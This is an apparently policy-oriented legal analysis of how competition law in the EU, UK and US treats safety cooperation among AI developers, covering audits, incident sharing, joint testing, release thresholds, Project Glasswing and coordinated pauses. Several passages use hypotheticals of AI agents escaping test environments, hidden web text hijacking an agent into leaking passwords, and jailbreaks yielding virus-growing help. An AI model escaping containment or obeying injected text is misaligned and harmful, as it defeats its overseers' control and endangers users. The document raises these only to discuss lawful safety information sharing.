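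The promise in OpenAI's charter to assist a leading rival instead of competing with it raised the most concern. If several developers agreed to make this promise, the agreement itself could break the law, even if none of them ever had to act on it. Helping the leading project later could be a second breach. Public announcements can also be risky. In a container shipping case that ended in 2016, the European Commission was concerned that companies were using press releases to signal future price rises to one another. Developers that publicly answer one another's statements about how long they will hold back a model could face a similar suspicion, although each is free to respond to what its rivals do.

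The promise would also be hard to exempt. Competition law normally assumes that a race gives customers better products, so the developers would have to prove that this race makes AI less safe. The agreement is more likely to meet the fourth condition if strong competitors remain outside it, but those competitors would keep the race going. Hua and Belfield advise each company to make the promise independently and not to press its rivals to follow. If companies do cooperate, they should start early and move the trailing company's researchers to safety work instead of closing its AI programme.

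Under a "heads-up" arrangement, a developer would tell its rivals before publishing research or releasing a model and give them a chance to object. This would reveal the developer's plans and give the companies an opportunity to agree on a delay, which could be a restriction by object. Hua and Belfield suggest sending the material instead to an independent body that applies published criteria.

Publication norms carry a similar risk if they are binding. Developers can usually agree on voluntary guidance about dangerous research, but a rule against releasing certain work could amount to a limit on output. The leading companies might also draft such a rule so that it mostly affects newcomers. Publishing a redacted version, or showing the full work only to trusted researchers, could provide much of the same protection with less restriction.

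If developers monitor one another's safety work, they will probably learn about each other's research and technology. This exchange is unlikely to qualify for an exemption because it isn't indispensable, since an outside auditor could usually do the job. But the auditor has to be independent. The Swiss consultancy AC-Treuhand helped companies that sold organic peroxides run a cartel. The Commission found that it had broken the law too, even though it didn't sell the chemicals itself, and a court upheld the decision in 2008. An AI auditor should therefore keep each client's secrets from the others, and any results it shares between them should be aggregated or anonymous. If an audit gives a company a real commercial advantage, every developer should be able to get one on fair terms.

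The fifth proposal, lending researchers to a rival to build trust, could be lawful as an ancillary restraint. Under the European test, the companies must show that their joint project would be impossible, not just harder, without the exchange of information. Hua and Belfield recommend contracts that limit what the visiting researchers may share, and desks well away from the sales team. They still expect some information to leak, since the visitors would mix with a rival's staff every day, and they think an independent body's own inspectors would be safer.

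### The car emissions case

The Commission's decision against five German carmakers shows how a lawful technical project can turn into a cartel. JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen for emissions technology* (2021) reports that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, met frequently between June 2009 and October 2014 to discuss cleaner diesel cars. Their engineers were working on a system that sprays a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. Ashurst notes that the meetings concerned how to satisfy EU pollution standards introduced in 2007.

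Much of this cooperation was lawful. The Commission told the companies that it did not object to them standardising the filler neck of the AdBlue tank, discussing quality standards for the fluid or jointly developing software to control the dose.

The problem was the carmakers' agreement on AdBlue tanks. DieselNet reports that they agreed on the size of the tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, and reached a common understanding of average AdBlue consumption. A car that uses more AdBlue can clean its exhaust more thoroughly, but it needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. After the agreement, each company knew that its rivals would not try to win customers with a much cleaner car. The Commission said the companies "colluded to avoid competition on cleaning better than what is required by law". OCCRP's *EU Fines VW, BMW $1B for Antitrust Violations* (2021) includes the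 Commission's statement that they had the technology to do better.

The Commission inspected the companies in 2017, set out its objections in 2019 and issued its decision on 8 July 2021. All of them admitted taking part and settled. The fines came to €875,189,000, according to EU Reporter's *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning*. Volkswagen owed about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, while Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on a restriction of technical development, and Kramer Levin record that the Commission reduced the fines by 20 per cent. The companies' admissions make the decision a much stronger precedent than the American carmakers' settlement of 1969.

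The lesson for AI developers matches Roger Alford's warning about quality fixing: rivals may set a minimum standard together, as long as they don't agree to stop there. If developers that shared a jailbreak test also agreed on how many weeks of testing was enough, they would be doing roughly what the carmakers did with their tanks. Showing that every model met the legal requirements would not help them, because the Commission's case did not depend on any car breaking the pollution limits.

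A pact to hold back a model's abilities is harder to classify. Developers could argue that they would be withholding a feature that might endanger the public, whereas the carmakers suppressed one that protected it. That difference would matter in an application for exemption, but the companies would still be agreeing to compete less on quality and innovation.

### The 2023 guidelines and AI safety

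In its 2023 guidelines, the European Commission added a chapter on agreements that pursue sustainability, such as those to cut pollution or improve animal welfare. The Commission reasons that companies and customers may ignore the harm they cause to others, and that governments should deal with most of this harm through regulation, but that cooperation between companies may help with what regulation misses. Askell and colleagues made much the same argument about AI in 2019, which raises the question of whether developers could use the chapter by analogy.

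The most useful part is a "soft safe harbour" for sustainability standards. An agreement that meets six conditions is unlikely to harm competition appreciably:

- Every interested competitor can take part in writing the standard, through a transparent process.
- Companies that don't want to join have no obligation to comply.
- Companies that do join remain free to apply a higher standard.
- The companies exchange no commercially sensitive information beyond what the standard needs.
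- Outsiders can adopt the standard later, on equal terms.
- Either the standard causes no significant rise in price or fall in quality, or the companies together have no more than 20 per cent of any affected market.

A minimum safety test for AI models could meet all six conditions. The leading developers would probably exceed the 20 per cent limit, so they would have to show that the test did not significantly raise prices or make their models worse. An agreement that fails a condition isn't automatically illegal, but the companies lose the presumption in their favour. They also can't pressure other companies to withdraw models that don't comply, because the Commission treats such pressure as a restriction by object.

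The Commission applies similar reasoning to information exchange. Competitors may usually share a database of suppliers that use unsustainable methods, as long as it doesn't reveal what any competitor has recently done or plans to do in the market. The same rule could allow a shared list of jailbreaks and their fixes that left out unreleased products and launch dates.

The analogy is much weaker for a slowdown. The Commission says explicitly that an agreement to limit the companies' output does not count as a sustainability standard. It does let competitors agree to phase out an unsustainable product, so developers might defend a rule that no model goes on sale without certain safeguards. An agreement to release nothing for six months sets no requirement that a model could meet, and looks much more like a limit on output.

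Another passage might help developers. The Commission will examine an agreement's effects if the companies can substantiate that its main object is sustainability and this casts reasonable doubt on whether it restricts competition by object. By analogy, developers with good evidence of a specific danger could ask for the same treatment. They would still need an exemption if the agreement turned out to harm competition, and the Commission will not overlook an output limit disguised as a sustainability measure.

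Colangelo (2024) reads the chapter as a cautious confirmation of the Commission's traditional position, with a somewhat broader view of which benefits count. Conventus Law reports that the Commission was worried about allowing too many agreements and declined to go as far as the Dutch and British authorities. The Commission seems unlikely to extend the chapter to AI unprompted, but companies can ask it for informal guidance on a new kind of sustainability agreement. Developers most need the analogy with sustainability agreements for a joint slowdown, where it offers the least support. They hardly need it for an open, voluntary safety standard, because the ordinary rules on standards already allow one.

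### The Chicken of Tomorrow

A Dutch plan to improve the lives of chickens shows how hard it can be to justify removing a product from sale for the good of others. In 2013, supermarkets, poultry farmers and meat processors agreed on the plan, called the Chicken of Tomorrow, to replace ordinary supermarket chicken by 2020 with meat from slower-growing birds that had somewhat more space. Shoppers would no longer have been able to buy the cheapest chicken in supermarkets.

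The Dutch competition authority, the ACM, asked whether shoppers would gain enough to make up for the higher price. It surveyed consumers and estimated that they would pay an extra €0.82 per kilogram for the improvements in animal welfare, the environment and public health. The changes would cost €1.46 per kilogram, so by this measure shoppers would lose €0.64 per kilogram. In 2015 the ACM published its conclusion that the plan restricted competition and did not qualify for exemption.

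On this approach, the chickens' welfare mattered only to the extent that shoppers were willing to pay for it. AI developers would face the same difficulty if an agreement mainly protected people who don't buy their products. The 2023 guidelines relax this a little by letting companies count benefits to the wider public if their customers substantially overlap with the people who benefit, and if the customers' own share of the benefit makes up for the harm they suffer. Developers have a better argument about overlap than the chicken farmers did, because hundreds of millions of people use AI models and a large disaster would endanger them along with everyone else. But developers would find it harder to provide evidence of the benefit, because nobody can reliably survey people on the value of a small and disputed reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

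Later events favour competition over the agreement. Supermarkets introduced their own higher-welfare chicken, and in 2020 the ACM reported that the birds they sold lived in better conditions than the agreement would have required. But campaigners had put the supermarkets under heavy public pressure, and shoppers could read a welfare label. Competition on AI safety will work as well only if customers can see which models are safer. That requires the kind of audits and shared tests that competition law already tends to favour.

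### The United Kingdom

The UK's equivalent of Article 101 is the Chapter I prohibition in the Competition Act 1998, which has almost the same wording and similar conditions for exemption. Since Brexit, British courts no longer have to follow new EU judgments, so the two systems may diverge, but a British company still has to comply with Article 101 if its agreement affects trade in the EU. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the UK rules, has been more lenient than the Commission towards agreements to fight climate change. Under guidance it issued in October 2023, companies can count the benefits of such an agreement to all UK consumers, including those who never buy the product. That approach would suit AI safety agreements well, because AI can harm people who never buy it. But the CMA limited the approach to climate change, so AI developers would have to persuade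 it to extend it to AI safety.

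## How the law applies to each form of cooperation

No court appears to have ruled on whether a safety agreement between AI developers breaks competition law. Any view of what developers may do is therefore an interpretation of older cases about products such as boilers and electrical pipes, and a court could disagree with it. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests.

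Four questions help to separate the safer arrangements from the riskier ones:

- Does it limit what any firm may build or release? If so, a court may treat it as an agreement to cut output.
- Does the information let rivals predict one another's plans? If so, exchanging it can be illegal in itself.
- Can outsiders join or comply on fair terms? If not, they may claim that the group has organised a boycott.
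- Would something less restrictive do? If so, the companies will probably lose under the American rule of reason, and fail the European test that a restriction must be indispensable.

The ratings below are estimates of the risk under US law.

| Form of cooperation | Limits releases? | Reveals plans? | Shuts others out? | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common audit method | No | Very little | Not if it is public | Low |
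| Sharing flaw and incident reports | No | Sometimes | If only members get warnings | Low |
| Joint testing before release | Briefly | Yes, unless testers keep it to themselves | Possibly | Moderate |
| Release threshold that each firm adopts for itself | Only by each firm's choice | Very little | If the leaders write it to suit their own products | Moderate |
| Agreement to release only audited models | Yes | Sometimes | If auditors are scarce | High |
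| Refusing to deal with outsiders | Yes, for the outsiders | Very little | Yes | Very high |
| Pacing agreement | Yes, by design | Yes, if members check compliance | Not necessarily | Very high |

### A common audit method

Suppose five developers pay an independent body to write a method for auditing claims about cyberattacks. The method specifies how many attempts the auditor makes, which tools the model gets and how to grade the results, but it sets no pass mark. The body publishes the method for anyone to use. Each developer decides whether to commission an audit and what to do about a bad result.

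Under a shared testing standard, developers remain free to release models, and customers get results they can compare. The main risk arises while developers discuss the draft. A company that presses for a test of attacks on power stations may be hinting that its next model can carry them out. The standards body can avoid this by collecting each company's suggestions separately and not revealing who made them.

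The developers would face much greater legal risk if they also agreed on the most they would pay an auditor. Competition law prohibits buyers from agreeing to hold down a price, just as it prohibits sellers from agreeing to raise one. In Mandeville Island Farms v. American Crystal Sugar (1948), the Supreme Court let farmers sue sugar refiners that had agreed to pay the same price for beets. If developers set up a common fund for audits, the fund's own managers should therefore negotiate the fees.

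### Flaw and incident reports

US agencies have long accepted that companies may warn one another about cyberattacks, and many AI safety reports are similar to those warnings. Mondaq puts model vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incident reports and defensive techniques in this group. Discussions of release timing, training investment and what models can do carry more risk of breaking competition law.

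Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test environment at developer A. Engineers at other companies need to know which weakness it used, what it did next and how A noticed. They don't need the size of the training run or the model's target launch date, so A can leave these out of its warning.

A model's capabilities are harder to leave out of a warning, because sometimes they are the danger. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with biological weapons. Rivals who receive such a warning learn something about a product they may soon have to compete with. Sharing this information is probably the riskiest part of the Forum's agreement under competition law, even though members may use it only for safety and security. A company could reduce the risk by explaining how it tested for the ability without giving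 its model's score.

Small developers could also complain if the leading companies shared the warnings only with each other, because the small developers' products would stay vulnerable for longer. A scheme could address most of this complaint by sending technical warnings to any developer that agrees to keep them confidential.

If A added in its report that it was keeping the model off the market until November, its rivals would know they had less reason to hurry. The date would not help anyone fix the flaw, so A would struggle to justify sharing it. If the rivals replied with their own dates, a plaintiff could argue that the companies were arranging a joint delay.

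### Joint testing before release

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, all the models were already on sale. Testing unreleased models could catch problems before they affected the public, but the testers would learn what a rival's product could do, and roughly when it would be released, weeks before the rival's customers saw it.

The companies could choose testers who have no say in commercial decisions, and send the detailed results only to the developer that owns the model. An outside laboratory would be safer still because it has no competing product, so the companies would need a reason to do the testing themselves. The best one is that they have private tests and experienced staff that outside laboratories may lack.

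A promise to wait three weeks for the results is fairly easy to defend as part of the testing. It would be much harder to defend if A could extend the wait whenever it found something worrying in B's model, because A would then have some control over when a competing product went on sale and would profit from delay. With a fixed deadline, A can report a serious flaw on the last day, but B decides whether to launch.

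### A release threshold that each firm adopts

A standards body might recommend that developers hold back any model that can complete more than a fifth of an agreed set of cyberattacks with its safeguards on. Each developer would decide whether to follow the recommendation, and could set a stricter limit or stop following the recommendation later. The recommended limit resembles the capability checkpoints in Dario Amodei's proposal for pacing, as Holland & Knight describe it. Under a checkpoint, a developer whose model shows a specified ability would have to meet specified safety requirements before developing the model further or releasing it.

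The threshold affects what companies release, but it restricts competition much less if each company decides for itself whether to adopt it. If developers tell one another that they will adopt the threshold only if the others do, a court could infer an agreement, as the Supreme Court did from the letter to film distributors in Interstate Circuit. A developer can protect itself by recording its own reasons and deciding before it knows what its rivals will do.

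Companies that help set a safety threshold can also use it against a rival. *The “Safety” Cartel*, published in the newsletter aicentral, points out that they can influence whether and when a competitor's model passes. The leading American case on this problem is Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head (1988), which concerned the pipes that protect electrical wiring in buildings.

A private fire safety association published a model electrical code that many state and local governments adopted as law. The code approved steel pipes, and a manufacturer of plastic pipes asked the association to approve them too. An expert panel agreed, but the association's members still had to vote on the proposal at their annual meeting. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. The companies paid the recruits' expenses, and group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals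 to direct the voting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

The plastic pipe manufacturer sued Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel pipes. The jury found that Allied had not broken any of the association's rules and had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic pipes were unsafe. But it also found that Allied had subverted the process and unreasonably restrained trade, and awarded $3.8 million in damages before trebling. The Supreme Court rejected Allied's defence that it had only been trying to influence legislation.

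The Court said that safety standards can do a lot for competition when experts judge products on their merits and procedures keep members from using the standard to suppress a competing product. That gives AI companies a reasonably clear model to follow. Under the ruling, though, sincere concern about a competitor's product will not excuse an attempt to control the vote.

The AI equivalent of the plastic pipe may be a model that people can download and run on their own computers. A rule requiring every model to have filters that its developer controls would exclude these models. A limit on how much dangerous help an attacker can get from a model would let their developers comply in another way, perhaps by removing dangerous material from the training data. If no method worked, the limit might still exclude the models, but because of a test result that the developers could challenge.

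One antitrust expert consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought that a standards organisation might deal with safety effectively under existing law. Another warned that industries have a long history of using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

The legal risk would rise sharply if the developers promised not to apply a stricter threshold than the agreed one. They would then be limiting competition on safety, much as the German carmakers limited competition on their exhaust systems.

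### Releasing only audited models

If developers promise one another to sell only models that have passed an audit, each gives up the freedom to launch any other model. The promise could therefore reduce output even if most models pass.

A shortage of auditors would make the restriction worse. Suppose five developers finish their models at the same time, and the approved auditors can examine only two models a month. Two models go on sale after one month, two more after two, and the last after three. The companies have not agreed on launch dates, but the last developer loses two months of sales to the first two. The companies could reduce this problem by approving more auditors, allocating places at random, and letting a developer launch if the auditors miss a deadline.

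A court would also ask why a label isn't enough, since customers could then choose whether to buy an unaudited model. The developers could reply that a cyberattack may harm people who never bought the model. This is a good argument for a law requiring audits, but a weaker defence in an American court. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel argued that the Supreme Court's decision against the engineers may prevent courts from balancing competitive harm against safety.

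The organisation that applies the standard can be liable too, as in American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel (1982). The society's safety code for boilers required a device to cut off the fuel when the water ran low. Hydrolevel had developed a new device with a time delay. An executive of the leading manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller, was vice-chair of the committee that interpreted this part of the code.

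He and the committee's chair helped draft a question to the committee about devices with a time delay. The chair then wrote a reply implying that such devices were unsafe, and the society sent it on its letterhead. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product. The Supreme Court held the society liable because the two men had acted with its apparent authority, even though it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it.

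An AI certification body could face the same liability if an employee of one developer helped interpret a rule against a rival developer. It should keep developers' staff out of decisions on their rivals' models, publish its interpretations and the reasons for them, and let the affected company appeal to people who took no part in the first decision.

The agreement would be easier to defend if developers had to complete an audit and publish the result, but could still launch a model that failed. The developers would lose only the time needed for the audit, and customers would get the information. Governments would also learn about dangerous models in time to use whatever powers they had. But this version would protect the public less, because a developer could ignore the result.

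### Refusing to deal with outsiders

Some developers will stay outside any voluntary scheme. Members could pressure them by persuading the large cloud companies not to rent computers to anyone without the group's safety certificate. That would be the kind of group boycott that US courts are most likely to condemn.

Cloud companies' investments in AI developers strengthen the suspicion. According to aicentral, Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI, and Amazon has a stake in Anthropic. Both sell computing power to other AI companies, so each could profit if a refusal held back a rival of the developer it partly owns.

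A narrower policy could deal with much of the danger. A cloud company could require customers to store powerful models securely and accept evidence from any competent auditor instead of insisting on the group's own certificate. It could also report a specific danger to the authorities.

The answer changes if each cloud company decides alone which customers to accept. In United States v. Colgate (1919), the Supreme Court recognised that a seller may generally choose its customers, as long as it isn't trying to create or keep a monopoly. Hua and Belfield add that conduct may comply with the EU's rules on agreements and still break its rules on abuse of a dominant position. A very large cloud company would therefore need good reasons for a refusal even if it decided alone.

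### Project Glasswing

A safety project can shut companies out without a formal boycott. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its new Claude Mythos model to companies and organisations in an initiative called Project Glasswing. The first members included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), Anthropic warned that the model could power cyberattacks unless software makers could first test it against their own defences.

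Madhavi Singh warned in ProMarket that the project might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. More than 40 companies had exclusive access to the model and would exchange sensitive technical information and best practices. Google, for example, could use Mythos to secure its browser, while competing browser makers could not. Smaller cybersecurity companies were also excluded, although CrowdStrike was a member. The excluded companies' products might be easier to attack once Anthropic released the model to everyone.

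Singh argued that the arrangement could amount to a joint refusal to deal. She also doubted that the danger was as great as Anthropic claimed, noting that OpenAI had held back GPT-2 as too dangerous in 2019 and that the feared large-scale harms did not follow its release. It was unclear how Anthropic had chosen the members, and large technology companies such as Meta and Oracle were missing. Singh suggested a Justice Department review, which could limit what information the members exchange, how long their exclusive access lasts and what they may use the model for.

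Anthropic's security reason only partly justifies giving some companies access to the model before others. If the model can find serious flaws in widely used software, releasing it to everyone at once also gives it to attackers. A repair to an operating system protects all its users, including companies outside the project. But neither point explains why a competing browser maker or a small cybersecurity company should have to wait.

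The project later became more open. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice* reported that Anthropic had revised its confidentiality policy to let members share findings and best practices with other companies' security teams, regulators and the public. CTV News' *Anthropic Mythos access to grow four-fold to about 200 Glasswing partners* reported a planned expansion. Both changes weaken the complaint about exclusivity, though a company benefits less from receiving a member's findings than from testing its own software with the model.

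Singh's case for fairer access is stronger than her suggestion of a cartel. Anthropic may generally choose its own customers, and a boycott claim would need evidence that the members had agreed with one another to keep others out. If Google or another member had been able to veto a competitor's application, the claim would be much more serious. Anthropic could reduce the risk by publishing its criteria, letting any company with important software apply, and setting an end date for the restrictions.

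### Four ways to organise a pause

A pacing agreement is the riskiest form of cooperation because its purpose is to limit how fast the members build or release models. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested that developers might jointly restrict the computing power used for training, the design of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Members would probably have to check one another's compliance, which could reveal their research plans. A court would also ask whether embedded evaluators would be enough, since each company can appoint them without consulting its rivals.

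In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a pause that starts only when tests reveal a dangerous ability. A developer whose model fails the tests stops certain work on it and alerts the other developers, which stop related work. The developers then analyse the danger, add safeguards and resume work once they meet agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett described four ways to organise such a pause and recognised antitrust law as a serious obstacle. The last column of the table below is a legal judgement.

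| Version | Why developers pause | Position under US law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Safest without a law, if each developer decides alone |
| Collective agreement | They have promised one another to pause | Very risky: a direct agreement to limit output |
| Single auditor | They have agreed to pause if the auditor fails any member's model | Still very risky: the auditor protects secrets, but the limit on output remains |
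| Legal requirement | The government orders it | Safest overall, if they do only what the law requires |

Using one auditor would give developers little protection under competition law if each signed up because it knew its rivals were doing the same. In Toys "R" Us v. FTC (2000), a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the retailer had organised a boycott among toy manufacturers. It dealt with each manufacturer separately, but each agreed to restrict what it sold to discount warehouse clubs on condition that its competitors did the same.

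The collective versions also stop developers whose own models have passed. Suppose each of five developers has a 10 per cent chance of failing the tests in a given year, and the results are independent. If one failure stops everyone, each developer's chance of pausing rises from 10 per cent to about 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵). The developers could argue that a dangerous ability found in one model may soon appear in others, but they would have to explain why testing the other models for it would not be enough.

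Even the voluntary version is risky if executives announce their intentions to one another in public. The subscribers who sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026 relied almost entirely on public statements. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Sam Altman's response as an acceptance. The complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and it does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

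The plaintiffs also cite an OpenAI executive's statement that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. That is better evidence of contact than similar opinions are, but the companies could lawfully have been discussing safety research or a proposal to Congress. Mathur-Ashton reported in November 2026 that the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case (*SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 2026). The ruling was procedural, so it did not settle whether the companies had made an agreement or whether one would be illegal.

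A pause would be easier to defend as part of a joint repair. Suppose several developers find that a flaw in shared software lets agents escape from their test environments. They agree to keep the affected agents switched off for two weeks while their engineers write and test a fix, and any company that fixes the flaw sooner may switch its agents back on. This restriction has a specific purpose and a short limit, unlike an open-ended promise to slow down until safety research catches up.

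### Safeguards and what they prevent

Legal guidance on Mondaq advises companies that cooperate on safety to define the project narrowly, limit exchanges of competitively sensitive information, keep making their own decisions, set rules for participation and governance, and consider whether the project could exclude competitors.

A neutral intermediary can keep rivals from seeing one another's confidential files. It receives the incident reports or test results, removes commercial information and passes on only what the others need. It needs to be as independent of the companies as an auditor. Using an intermediary cannot make a limit on output lawful, as the single-auditor version of a pause shows.

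Companies can also combine or delay data so that nobody can work out a rival's current plans. Averages hide very little in a small group. If A and B publish an average testing time of eight weeks and A took six, A can calculate that B took ten. In a group of five, A can calculate only the average of the other four.

US agencies once gave hospitals and other healthcare providers a rough rule for surveys of prices and wages. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and at least five providers had to contribute to each figure, with none accounting for more than 25 per cent of it. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, so following it no longer gives legal protection, but it is still a useful starting point. AI developers may need a longer delay for some information, because a three-month-old plan may describe a model that is still months from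 release.

Written limits on topics stop a safety meeting from turning into a discussion of launch dates. The agenda should list what the engineers may discuss, and a lawyer should attend to end any conversation that goes beyond it. Accurate minutes can show that the companies kept to the rules, but they will help a plaintiff if the companies broke them.

Open membership makes it harder for the leading companies to use a safety scheme against newcomers. The conditions for joining should concern safety and confidentiality, and small developers should be able to afford the fees. A company that doesn't join should still be able to use the standard and prove that it complies. An appeals process would help when members have a commercial reason to reject an applicant.

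Developers' most important protection is to make release decisions independently, because this avoids an agreement to limit output. Each developer should decide for itself whether a test result justifies a delay, record its reasons and keep the decision from its rivals until it is public. This protection has a drawback for safety, because a developer that remains free to launch can't assure its rivals that it will wait.

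## Legal protections that already exist in the United States

A developer that makes its own release decisions avoids the worst antitrust risk, but its joint safety work could still lead to a lawsuit. Congress, the courts and the antitrust agencies have created several protections that lower this risk. These protections vary greatly in strength, and Mondaq warns against treating "exemption", "safe harbor" and "guidance" as interchangeable.

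A statutory exemption is an act of Congress that takes certain conduct outside antitrust law. A statutory limit on liability leaves the conduct under antitrust law but makes courts judge it more leniently or reduces what the loser has to pay. Agency guidance explains how the Justice Department and the FTC read the law and which cases they are likely to bring. A promise not to prosecute comes from the agency that would otherwise bring the case, and it covers one plan. "Safe harbor" can mean a clause in a statute or a paragraph in an agency's guidelines, so a company needs to know which kind it is relying on.

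| Protection | Whom it binds | Does it stop private lawsuits? | Does it stop state lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory exemption | Courts and federal agencies | Yes, for the conduct it covers | Yes under federal law; under state law only if Congress overrides that too |
| Statutory limit on liability | Courts | No, but plaintiffs may win less | No, but states may win less |
| Agency guidance | Nobody, strictly speaking | No, though a judge may find it persuasive | No |
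| Promise not to prosecute | At most, the agency that made it | No | No |

An agency can explain how it reads an existing antitrust exemption, as the FTC did for workers' organisations in January 2025, but only Congress can create a new one. For example, the Supreme Court refused to give the NCAA special treatment in *Alston*, but in late September 2026 the Senate voted 77–22 for a bill that would exempt the college sports body, according to Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026).

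### Joint research

The main statutory limit on liability is the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*. The original 1984 act covered only research. Congress added joint production in 1993 and standards bodies in 2004.

The Act covers joint ventures for experiments, systematic study, basic engineering techniques, prototypes, and the collection and exchange of research information. Two developers jointly studying why AI agents escape from test environments would probably qualify. Felstead also thinks a well-drafted AI safety project could fit the definition.

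A qualifying venture gets two benefits. The first, which is automatic, is that no court may treat the venture as illegal per se under federal antitrust law or any similar state law. A plaintiff therefore has to prove harm to competition, and most rule-of-reason cases fail at that step.

The second benefit is a limit on damages, and the companies have to file a notice to get it:

1. The developers sign a written agreement, say on 1 March.
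2. Within 90 days, so by 30 May, one of them sends a notice to both the attorney general and the FTC. It names the members and describes the nature and aims of the project.
3. Within 30 days, one of the agencies publishes a short notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The companies see the text first and can still withdraw, but then they lose the protection.
4. The limit takes effect on publication, or after 30 days if the agencies publish nothing.
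5. If another developer joins or one leaves, the venture has to file again within 90 days.

The agencies never approve the project, and they can still sue to stop it. The notice only changes what a plaintiff can collect. If a court finds that a notified venture broke the law and caused $100 million of harm, its members owe $100 million under the Act, plus interest and the plaintiff's legal costs, instead of the $300 million they would ordinarily owe. The same limit applies if a state sues on behalf of its residents, or if the plaintiff relies on state antitrust law. A defendant that wins can also recover its legal costs if the claim was frivolous or in bad faith.

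For safety work, the exclusions matter as much as the benefits. The Act does not protect:

- exchanges of information about costs, prices, sales or marketing that the project does not reasonably require;
- agreements that restrict how members sell or provide their own products;
- agreements that restrict what members produce outside the venture;
- limits on members' other research, unless they are reasonably necessary to stop someone misusing the venture's confidential information;
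- agreements to divide up a market.

The Act would therefore give no protection to a pacing agreement, whether the agreement limited releases, training runs or research. Felstead has asked Congress to change this.

The exclusions also affect more modest projects, such as joint testing in which two developers promise not to launch until the tests end. The testing looks like covered research, but the Act excludes agreements that restrict how each company provides its own product, even if the project needs the restriction. A court might well uphold the promise as an ancillary restraint. If it didn't, customers harmed by the delay could claim triple damages even though the companies had filed a notice. Developers can keep the whole project inside the Act by testing without the promise, but then one of them might launch before the tests end.

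The damages limit has extra conditions for joint production. If developers built a shared safety filter, for example, the limit would apply only if the main production facilities were in the United States. Each company, and whoever controls it, would also have to be American or come from a country that gives American companies equal antitrust treatment in joint production. These conditions don't apply to pure research, so foreign developers can join it more easily.

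### Standards bodies and their members

The 2004 amendment gives similar protection to organisations that write voluntary standards. It covers writing, revising and interpreting a standard, and using it to check whether products conform. The organisation must follow procedures that provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. A body run by three leading AI developers that gave no one else a real say would have difficulty meeting these requirements.

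The amendment protects the organisation but not the companies that take part in it, because the Act's definition of a "standards development organization" explicitly excludes participants. A company keeps its full liability if its employee takes part directly in the work and the company is in a line of business likely to benefit directly from it. The organisation's full-time staff keep the protection.

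If an AI standards body adopted a test that unfairly shut out downloadable models, and a court put the harm at $10 million, the body would owe $10 million, provided it had filed its notice. A developer that gained from the exclusion and whose engineer helped write the test could owe $30 million. In the 1982 boiler case, the same rule would have reduced the engineering society's liability but not that of McDonnell & Miller, whose executive had helped draft the damaging question.

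Congress sensibly gave less protection to the companies on a standards committee, because they have an incentive to rig the standard. But this means the developers with the most to contribute get the least protection. They could reduce the problem by doing the underlying research in a notified joint venture and letting the standards body's own staff turn the results into a standard.

### Sharing cyber threats

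In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement on sharing cybersecurity information. According to Mondaq's summary, the agencies thought properly designed exchanges of technical threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement reassured companies about the agencies' intentions, but it couldn't stop a customer or competitor from suing.

Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts some information sharing from antitrust law. Under the Act, as quoted by Felstead, exchanging cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes "shall not be considered a violation of any provision of antitrust laws". The exemption covers exchanges between companies as well as reports to the government. It doesn't permit price fixing, boycotts or exchanges about future competitive plans, so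 if a developer included a launch date in a threat warning, the Act would not protect the disclosure of that date.

The Act suits some AI incidents much better than others. If hidden text on a web page hijacks an AI agent and makes it leak passwords, a description of that text closely resembles a cyber threat indicator. A jailbreak that makes a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus is harder to fit, because nobody has attacked a computer system in the usual sense. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he could make a good argument for applying the existing definitions to much of what AI needs. But he wanted Congress to add terms for attacks such as distillation, which copies a stronger model through its answers.

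A bigger problem is that the exemption keeps expiring. Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025. Legislators have since renewed it for short periods in government funding bills, but it has lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

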